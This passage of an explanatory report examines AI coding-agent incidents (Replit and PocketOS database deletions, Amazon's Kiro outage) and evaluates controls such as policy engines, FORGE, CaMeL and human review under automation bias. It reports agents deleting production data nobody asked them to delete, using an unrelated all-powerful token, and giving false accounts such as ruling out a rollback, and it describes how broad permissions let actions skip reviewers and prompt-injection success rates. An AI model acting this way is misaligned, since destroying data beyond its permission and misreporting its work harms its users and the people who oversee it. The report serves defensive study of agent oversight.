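A reviewer model could have stopped the deletion without any outside evidence, because the command contradicted the warnings in Lemkin's messages. It would have needed to keep track of those warnings over days of conversation. A separate test database, or a read-only connection to the live one, would have stopped the deletion however the agent behaved. Lemkin would probably have refused a request to delete live data. But if the request on an approval screen had been only to reset "the database", he might have thought it meant a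 test copy.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would separate the two databases automatically. He also promised a planning mode in which the agent could discuss an app without changing it. NDTV reported that he offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. According to TechTarget, Masad told users that the agent had lacked the right internal documents, which may explain its false statement about rollback.

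According to Replit's documentation, the agent can no longer modify the production database and reads live data only from a read-only copy. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. But if the new version renames a column and the user fails to confirm that it is a rename, Replit deletes the data in that column.

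### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms and other rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to the AI Incident Database, it lost its production database on 24 April 2026 to an agent in the coding tool Cursor, which was running Claude Opus 4.6. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, at length. The events ran as follows:

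1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch between login credentials.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
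4. It sent Railway a delete request. The token allowed every kind of operation, and Railway's system carried out the request at once.
5. The volume contained the production database and its backups, so PocketOS lost both.

The deletion took nine seconds. The most recent backup PocketOS could recover was three months old, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could restore anything newer. Railway eventually did restore newer data, and Abdelwahab writes on the company's blog that the customer is running again with all its data. The harm was therefore a long outage and the disruption it caused for PocketOS's customers.

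The main check on the agent was a written rule against destructive or irreversible commands in git, a version-control program, unless the user asked for them. The rule did not literally cover the agent's request to Railway, which was not a git command. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified this. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it after the event and it could be plausible but wrong. Replit's agent had sounded just as certain when it wrongly ruled out a rollback.

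A reviewer model would have had two warning signs, because nobody had asked for the deletion and the token had nothing to do with the task. But the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so the reviewer would have had to look it up at Railway to learn that it held live data.

A token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion. Crane also complained that Railway did not ask him to type "DELETE" to confirm. Such a prompt protects against human slips, but an agent can type the word too. To check an agent, the confirmation has to reach a person through a channel the agent cannot use.

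PocketOS and Railway emphasise different parts of the permission failure. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning of how much the token could do, and that he would never have stored it had he known. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) reports that the agent found a long-lived, account-wide token on a developer's machine. Both accounts can be true, since PocketOS left the token within the agent's reach and Railway let the token delete databases.

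Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion within 48 hours, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Railway has now added the same 48-hour period to the interface. An agent with a broad token could probably still take an app offline, but the app's owner could restore the data much sooner.

### Amazon's disputed outages

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at AWS. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. Both sides agree that one outage happened in December 2025, and GeekWire reported both accounts of it. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending.

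| | Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 13 hours | "Extremely limited": one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Cause | Engineers let the coding agent Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment | User error: someone had misconfigured a role, which is a set of permissions |
| Second outage | AI tools were involved in another recent disruption | None at AWS; the event took place elsewhere in Amazon |

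Both explanations of the cause could be true. The role may have given Kiro too much permission, and Kiro may then have shown poor judgement by deleting a live environment that needed only a smaller change. Amazon does not say in its post what Kiro did, but argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the error, but replies that in this case an AI agent made it.

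A narrower role would have blocked the deletion whichever account is right. A person or a reviewer model could also have refused it if Kiro's plan had gone to them first, but the newspaper's sources said the engineers had let the agent act without human intervention. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. A colleague reviewing the access should notice an overly broad role, but may never see what the agent later does with that access.

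In March 2026, bad advice from an AI agent contributed to a failure on Amazon's retail website. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the site had four serious incidents in one week. In the worst, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

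According to that account, the agent did not change anything itself, so restricting its permissions would not have helped. A reviewer model that relied on the same wiki might well have accepted the advice. A simple rule could have flagged any page that nobody had updated for a year, although old pages are often still correct. The engineer was the human check, but would have needed to know how the current system worked, or ask someone who did, to catch the mistake.

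The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was for. Amazon's statements are hard to reconcile. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error spread too far. That could explain why the damage was so widespread, but it leaves out the agent's bad advice.

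### What case reports leave out

None of these cases gives a failure rate, because nobody has published how many similar tasks agents completed safely. Two deleted databases would be far more alarming in 10,000 comparable tasks than in ten million. Companies also have little reason to announce that a reviewer model stopped a deletion, so successful checks rarely become public.

The public cases are probably not typical either. Customers notice a missing database within minutes, and a founder who has lost one may write about it on social media. But if an agent wrongly refuses someone a loan, the applicant may never learn of the error. News reports may therefore overstate how common permission failures in software are relative to bad judgements about people.

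Collections of incidents inherit these gaps and can add errors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incident monitor whose entries are partly AI-generated. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) counts at least two AWS outages, a number Amazon disputes. It also calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized", although the newspaper's sources had said engineers allowed them. Someone counting causes from such entries would blame the Kiro outage on an agent that exceeded its authority, while Amazon would blame a badly configured role.

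A company can get better evidence from its own systems by logging every action its agents attempt, including those that a control blocks. It would then know how often its agents try to do something they should not, and which control stops them.

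## Fixed rules enforced by software

Jason Lemkin's code freeze and PocketOS's ban on destructive commands existed only as text for an agent to read. A policy engine enforces such rules with separate software that must allow an action before the agent can take it. AWS released one in March 2026 for AgentCore, its platform for running agents (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

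### How a policy engine decides

Suppose a customer-service agent wants to refund $300. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the request takes this path:

1. The model outputs a request for the refund tool, with the amount and other details filled in.
2. The request goes to a gateway, which sits between the agent and its tools.
3. The policy engine reads the identity behind the request, the tool, the target system and the details.
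4. It compares these with written rules and returns a decision to allow or deny.
5. The gateway passes the request to the tool or refuses it, and logs the decision.

Developers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language. One example from AWS permits a user called "refund-agent" to issue refunds of less than $500. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine refuses any request that no "permit" rule covers, and a single "forbid" rule overrides every permit. If another rule forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, the agent cannot refund $300 on a 120-day-old order, even though the amount is within its limit.

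Some facts in a request are more trustworthy than others. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that the user's identity comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the tool's inputs come from the model. This matters little for the amount, since the tool pays out the same figure that the rule checked. But the order date in AWS's 90-day example is also an input, and if the agent misreads it, the engine will apply the rule to the wrong date. According to AWS's documentation, the tool's inputs are the only context a Cedar rule can read, so a company needs other software to supply or verify such facts from its own records.

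Cedar also evaluates each request separately, so it can't require one action to follow another (InfoQ, 2026). AWS has added a second language, Dogwood, for this purpose. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that require an earlier approval, limit how often an action runs or keep a running total under a threshold. These rules use the history of one session, so a change of bank details in yesterday's session would not appear in today's history.

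Software can mathematically check rules written in a restricted language like Cedar before anyone uses them. AWS's analysis can find a rule that permits everything, a rule that can never apply, or a "forbid" that cancels a "permit". It can also report that an edited rule allows more than the old one did. It can't detect that someone typed a limit of €500,000 instead of €50,000, because the rule is valid with either limit.

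### The rule for the invoice

The manufacturer in the invoice example could refuse any payment to bank details that changed within the last seven days, unless two authorised people have approved it. In plain pseudocode, the rule looks like this:

```
An agent requests a payment: supplier, account, amount

Read the supplier's record and the approval log
If either cannot be read:
    REFUSE
If the account differs from the one in the supplier's record:
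    REFUSE
If the account in the record changed less than 7 days ago:
    Count the different authorised people who approved
        this supplier, this account and this amount
    If the count is less than 2:
        REFUSE
ALLOW
```

Suppose the intake agent treats the criminal's email as genuine and enters the new account on Monday. On Tuesday the matching agent reports a match, a reviewer model approves the payment and the supervisor agent tells the payment agent to send €48,000. The software refuses because the account changed one day ago and no person has approved the payment. The agents' conclusions can't affect the result because the rule doesn't use them as inputs.

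This protection depends on three conditions. The payment agent must have no other way to reach the bank. The database must record the date of each change itself and prevent agents from editing that date. The approvals must come from people who sign in with their own accounts, so that an agent can't create an approval.

Even then, the seven-day limit has a serious weakness, because many companies pay invoices about 30 days after they receive them. If the intake agent updates the account when the invoice arrives, the seven days will be over long before the payment is due. It would be safer to refuse every payment to a new account until two people have confirmed the account, however long that takes.

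A sample rule from AWS shows how easily a rule can check the wrong fact. It permits a transfer only if the agent has looked up the receiving account's balance within the past hour. This prevents a transfer to an account number the agent has invented, but not a transfer to a criminal's account, which also has a balance to look up.

### Limits on what an agent can reach or lose

A payment rule covers one kind of action. Other controls limit the damage from actions that nobody foresaw.

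| Control | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent can't reach files, networks or systems outside the boundary | The boundary has no gaps, and nothing inside needs protection from the agent |
| Spending limit | Losses from payments can't exceed a set amount in a given period | The software counts every payment, and the agent can't raise the limit |
| Separate credentials | The agent can do only what its own login permits | The login is narrow, and the agent can't find a broader one |
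| Reversible transactions | The company can undo an action for a set period | Someone notices in time, and nobody outside has already acted on it |
| Automatic refusal | Nothing goes ahead when a check fails to run | Refusing is safer than acting |

OpenAI (2026) describes using several of these controls on its own coding agents in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. Besides the sandbox, a network policy lets the agents reach expected websites, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The company keeps the agents' login details in the operating system's protected storage and ties them to its business account. Storing login details this way would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent found a powerful token in an ordinary file.

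A spending limit has to apply to the total an agent spends. With a limit of €50,000 per payment, an agent could still lose €480,000 in ten payments of €48,000. A limit of €60,000 a day would stop the second payment. If the software counts only within a session, as AWS's temporal rules do, starting a new session may reset the total.

Actions are easiest to reverse inside a company's own systems. Railway, for example, now keeps deleted data for 48 hours. Payments are harder to reverse, because the company can't recover money that a criminal has withdrawn. But it can schedule each transfer for the next morning and let people cancel it until then. This lets monitoring prevent a loss, provided someone checks the scheduled transfers overnight.

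Developers also have to decide what happens when a check itself breaks down. AWS warns that its gateway denies all tool requests if it lacks the permissions it needs to consult the policy engine. By contrast, in the airline experiment in *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) let an action go ahead if the code that checks it crashes. This avoids blocking good actions because of a programming error, but it would be a poor choice for payments, since anyone who could crash the check could also get past it. Refusing can also be unsafe. A hospital system that refuses every drug order during a fault could delay urgent treatment, so it needs a manual procedure.

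A rule can also be switched on without stopping anything. AWS offers a log-only mode, which records what a rule would have decided but doesn't enforce it. This is a good way to count false alarms before the rule is enforced, but until someone changes the setting, the company is only monitoring.

### The same rules in a prompt and in code

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it in the prompt, the text that instructs the model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts with FORGE, a monitor that checks every action against written rules before the action runs. FORGE also records which messages and documents may have influenced each action, so it can block an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a secret file contributed to it.

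In one test, a team of five agents assessed whether certain drugs were linked to health problems. The agents needed a supervisor's approval before reading drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. When only the prompt stated this rule, they read labels without approval 40 times in 15 runs. With FORGE, they never did, because the monitor blocked 40 attempts, and the agents then obtained approval and tried again. Every run in both groups reached the correct answer, and the average run took 67 seconds with FORGE and 59 without it.

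| Measure | Prompt alone | Prompt and FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised readings of drug labels, 15 runs | 40 | 0 |
| Airline tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline tasks completed in all four attempts | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Successful attacks through planted text | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary tasks completed in the attack benchmark | 83.7% | 62.5% |

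The airline and retail tests used Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, all with the full written policy in their prompts throughout. Enforcing the rules in code therefore helped even when the models already had them in writing. After FORGE blocked a forbidden cancellation, for example, the agent could still go on to take the correct action. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model. Success in those 33 rose by 31 percentage points, enough to account for the whole overall gain. The benefit varied by model, with GPT-5.2 gaining 14.5 points on airline tasks and Gemini losing 1.5.

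The last two rows show a much less favourable trade-off. Rules that stopped nearly all attacks also stopped the agent, an older GPT-4o, from finishing about a fifth of the ordinary tasks. A stricter set of rules lowered the attack rate to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. A company that lost that many tasks would probably loosen the rules.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured violations directly on the same airline and retail benchmark. The agent had the policy in its prompt, yet 66.3% of its changes to airline bookings and other records broke the policy. Enforcing the policy in code reduced this to 2.6%. In retail, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of a clause about confirming changes with the customer, and falls to 36.8% on a looser one. The agent also made fewer changes with the rules in force, 116 instead of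 353. Yu and colleagues work for the company that developed the system.

Newer models follow prompts better but still break rules. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes designed to provoke violations. When the model had not seen the policy, it made forbidden tool calls in over 98% of episodes. With the policy in its prompt, it still did so in 13–15%. A company could accept that rate for rules about the tone of an email, but hardly for rules about bank transfers.

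A rule enforced by code can still be broken undetected if the code checks too little. *ActPlane* (2026) tested 38 rules taken from software projects. Three methods each detected only 34–40% of violations, including a prompted model and software that looked for forbidden patterns in an agent's tool requests. Enforcement in the operating system, where a command's actual effects are visible, detected 77.2%. A model translated the written rules into each system's format, so bad translations may explain some of the misses.

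### CaMeL and the separation of instructions from data

CaMeL, a 2025 design, prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One model sees the user's request but no emails or documents, and it writes a short program that sets the steps in advance. A second model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and applies security rules before each tool runs.

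If the manufacturer asked such a system to pay an invoice, text in the criminal's email could not add a step that sends out the customer list. But the program needs an account number, and the email could still supply it. To stop the payment, the company would have to add a rule that account numbers can come only from the supplier file.

Yu and colleagues report that in CaMeL's main test, the agent completed 77% of tasks with the protections and 84% without them. Across six model configurations, the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points, so the seven-point loss is not a safe estimate for other models.

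The guarantee also applies only to a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it can fail when one CaMeL agent includes untrusted text in an instruction to another, because the second agent treats the instruction as trusted. In their test of agent teams, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately and 0.0% when the agents also kept instructions and data apart in their messages. Although 0.2% is small, an attacker would look for the attacks that still work. A company with a supervisor agent therefore has to protect the messages between agents as well as each agent.

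### What fixed rules cannot judge

The payment rule can detect a changed account, but not whether the invoice is genuine. A criminal's invoice for goods that never arrived would pass if it used an account the company has paid for years. A rule for loans can check that every refusal includes a reason and that the reason matches a field in the application. It can't establish whether the explanation is fair to the applicant or was the real reason for the refusal.

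Sometimes a rule can't tell good cases from bad ones with the evidence it can use. In the NOMOS banking test, a rule let the agent pay only accounts the user had named or paid before. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only on the bill. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent diverted money to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allowed.

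Missing facts cause a similar problem. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks where compliance depended on facts they couldn't see. Adding the organisation's rules to the prompt reduced violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. A fixed rule can do better only if someone gives it access to the missing facts, and it will consistently enforce the wrong result if those facts are false.

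Writing the rules is also error-prone, especially when a model translates them from a company handbook. In NOMOS, the sentence "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked the tools for authenticating users, so no conversation could proceed. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules that the model proposed. Rules that people write by hand can also block the wrong actions. Reddy and colleagues wrote four rules for airline bookings, which raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. One rule was right all 161 times it refused an action, but another was right in only 5% of its refusals.

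FORGE's guarantee depends on every relevant action passing through the monitor and on the monitor receiving accurate facts. Palumbo and colleagues add that the monitor will permit any unsafe action that the policy's rules allow. They also name channels the monitor doesn't cover, such as code that opens its own network connection.

### How people loosen the rules

A rule that interrupts people too often gives them a reason to weaken it. Anthropic reported that, in June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking. It gives 5% for rules that allow any command, and another 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind is almost as broad, because a Python program can run other commands, delete files or send data over the internet.

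Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all these users or only of those who had written rules. Nearly half of all these users had a rule that permits almost anything on the first reading, and closer to a quarter did on the second. The share of users with rules of their own was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Other figures support this. About 62% of users had skipped permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about a command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips the prompts. Anthropic's documentation recommends that mode only in isolated environments, where the agent can't cause damage. Some of these users may have worked in such environments, but the figures don't show how many. Anthropic published the figures to support its case for auto mode.

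Unlike developers who can change their own settings, payments clerks usually can't edit the bank's limits. A company can restrict agents' settings in the same way. OpenAI's administrators set requirements for Codex that its employees can't override, and Anthropic lets administrators disable the mode that skips prompts. Administrators are then the ones tempted to loosen the rules, since they hear the complaints when a rule blocks good work. AWS's comparison of old and new rules would help, because it shows administrators when a small edit permits more than they intended.

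### Fixed rules first, then a model, then people

Claude Code and Codex both combine fixed rules with a reviewer model and a person. For supplier payments, the same order could work as follows:

1. Fixed rules refuse what is never acceptable, such as a payment above the daily limit. They also send certain payments straight to people, such as those to a new account.
2. A reviewer model examines the remaining payments for problems that no rule describes, such as an invoice for a service the company doesn't seem to use.
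3. People decide the cases that the rules reserve for them and those that the model flags.

The second step is useful because some errors depend on what the user meant. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode's reviewer caught the mismatch. A rule against assigning that role would be too broad, because someone may legitimately need it another time.

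If a payment has to pass every step, the order of the steps does not affect which payments go through. Running the rules first only saves the cost of having a model review payments that the rules would reject. The order matters when a rule can approve an action outright, because the action then skips the later steps. A broad permission to run Python would therefore bypass both the reviewer and the prompt for human approval. Auto mode ignores such permissions, but Anthropic calls its list of them "best-effort". OpenAI likewise advises Codex users to permit narrow commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, rather than whole programming languages.

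A product can also combine the first two steps. For example, AWS lets a rule refuse a request if a model's score for a suspected attack is above a threshold. The comparison with the threshold is deterministic, but the score is a model's judgement and can be wrong. A buyer should therefore ask which inputs to each rule come from a model.

Researchers have tested the first step most thoroughly, though on simulated bookings, payments and files. In Ghafouri's hospital simulation, the first two steps together, fixed rules and a majority vote of models, caught more planted errors than either did alone. Ji and colleagues found the opposite in Claude Code, where the exemption for file edits let unauthorised actions bypass the reviewer. OpenAI's snapshot of Codex actions covers all three steps but doesn't include the number of errors each one caught.

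None of these tests measured the third step by itself. People would have more time for each case, but the remaining cases would be the hardest. An approver who knows that fixed rules have already passed a payment may also check it less carefully.

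## Studies of whether human reviewers catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. An approver shows this bias when they check a payment less carefully because software has already passed it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described the tendency in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting mistake: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag.

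### Why a reviewer misses an error

Automation bias is only one possible reason why an approver might release the €48,000 payment to the criminal. The cause is fatigue if the approver would have stopped the payment first thing in the morning but not after 150 others, and lack of time if there was only a minute for each payment. It is lack of information if the screen did not show that the account had changed, in which case a more sceptical approver would have released the payment too. The cause is automation bias if the approver would have refused the payment without the machine's recommendation. To measure automation bias, researchers therefore have to vary the recommendation and keep everything else the same.

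*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that traced automation bias to limited attention. People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to keep track of.

People also miss errors when no machine is advising them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper. A low catch rate, such as the 13.6% among Anthropic's testers, therefore does not by itself establish automation bias.

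### Doctors who received wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and place each in a standard category of suspicion for cancer. The researchers suggested a category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

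| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on those cases would not learn which ones could catch the machine's mistakes.

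The gap between the columns overstates the harm, because the first column includes any help the radiologists got from correct suggestions. Other studies compared wrong advice with no advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites one in which wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another, in which wrong AI advice reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals to below their unaided level.

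A randomised trial in Pakistan tested how doctors used diagnostic advice from a language model. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

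Doctors whose ChatGPT advice contained inserted errors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose advice had none. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

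The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case and knew that language models make mistakes, so haste or ignorance is unlikely to explain the result. But the trial had no group without AI, and some of the difference may come from losing three pieces of good advice. The doctors also could not examine the patients or ask them questions.

Doctors do not always accept software's output in practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted the software's label on about a quarter of the heart traces it had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, which suggests that they rejected most of the other wrong labels. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, a classifier could not distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This is evidence against doctors copying the chatbot's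 output wholesale, but the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have caught any.

### Recruiters and lenders who knew about the bias

Reviewers sometimes follow an AI's advice even when they know what is wrong with it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group decided alone. Another received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

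Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Automation bias may be only part of the explanation. The researchers paid participants according to how well a chosen applicant did at sums or how much the applicant repaid. The generic AI was also more accurate, at about 91–92% against 84.5% for the fair one, although the researchers did not check this on separate data. Participants could therefore have followed the generic AI to earn more. In interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A loan officer with a monthly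 target may do the same, even when the screen clearly warns of bias.

### People and AI across 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive g means the person and the AI together did better than what they were compared with.

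| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

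Combinations lost performance on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. Approving a payment or a loan is a task of this kind. Combinations seemed to gain on creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

The result depended even more on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone reached 81% and the AI again reached 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a human approver adds most where the person has knowledge the model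 lacks, and may make decisions worse where the model is better at the task.

These results, like a miss rate, count every mistake equally, so they understate the value of an approver who wrongly holds 20 good payments but stops one €48,000 fraud.

The pattern has continued with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the estimates are less certain than their narrow confidence intervals suggest.

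### Twice the output from 802 developers

People in these experiments had time to look at every case, but they don't when agents produce work faster than people can read it. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output of merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

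| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, to about 1.5 times, to the use of AI. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell six points. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests.

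The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Of every 100 earlier pull requests, 11 had no human review and 39 had a written comment. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every earlier 100. Roughly 99 of those 310 had no human review, about nine times as many as before, and 65 had a comment. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

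The steady merge rate is weak evidence of review quality, because reviewers who approve everything also produce a high merge rate. Reverts are better evidence, but they miss faults that nobody notices and faults that developers patch instead. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones, because they did not have the company's issue records. They did find that developers were not unusually likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes.

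These results may mean that the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, that human review never caught much, or that the defects have not surfaced yet. He et al. claim only that quality did not suddenly drop.

Evidence from other projects is mixed on how often people review AI-written code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of agents' pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, but the paper notes that maintainers may have inspected them without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests written without detectable AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those written with AI. This gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so it may be due more to which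 developers use AI than to how reviewers treat the code.

### Approval without understanding

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that approvals like these can leave nobody responsible in any meaningful sense. To be responsible for a decision, in their account, someone needs both authority, the formal right to approve it, and capacity, enough time and access to understand what it does and how it could fail. The argument then runs as follows:

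1. Agents can produce decisions faster than any fixed group of people can check them.
2. Each decision still needs a person's individual approval, and the organisation values speed over depth.
3. Beyond some threshold, the time per decision is too short to understand it, so the approver relies on substitutes such as a message that all tests passed.
4. The approver still has authority but no longer has capacity, and nobody else has both.

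An approver with 200 payments to review in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check, including a call to the supplier, takes ten minutes, the approver can check at most 48. The signature on the other 152 is not evidence that anyone properly checked them.

Romanchuk and Bondar present no data and state that their conclusion "does not require empirical validation", because it follows from their assumptions. The first assumption is sound for software agents. The second describes a choice a company can change. If fixed rules release payments to established accounts and leave ten payments a day for the approver, spending ten minutes checking each one takes less than two hours.

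The sudden threshold is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that reviewers spread their time evenly, but they can read a few cases closely and approve the rest with little scrutiny. The data from He and colleagues fit this pattern better, since the median reviewer kept writing the same number of reviews with comments while approvals without comments increased. However, a comment doesn't prove that the reviewer understood the change.

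They also argue that extra automated checks make matters worse, because a list of passed checks is quicker to read than the code. Human review did fall at He and colleagues' company as automated review spread. But the company deliberately let changes skip human review, so its figures cannot show that passed checks made people less attentive.

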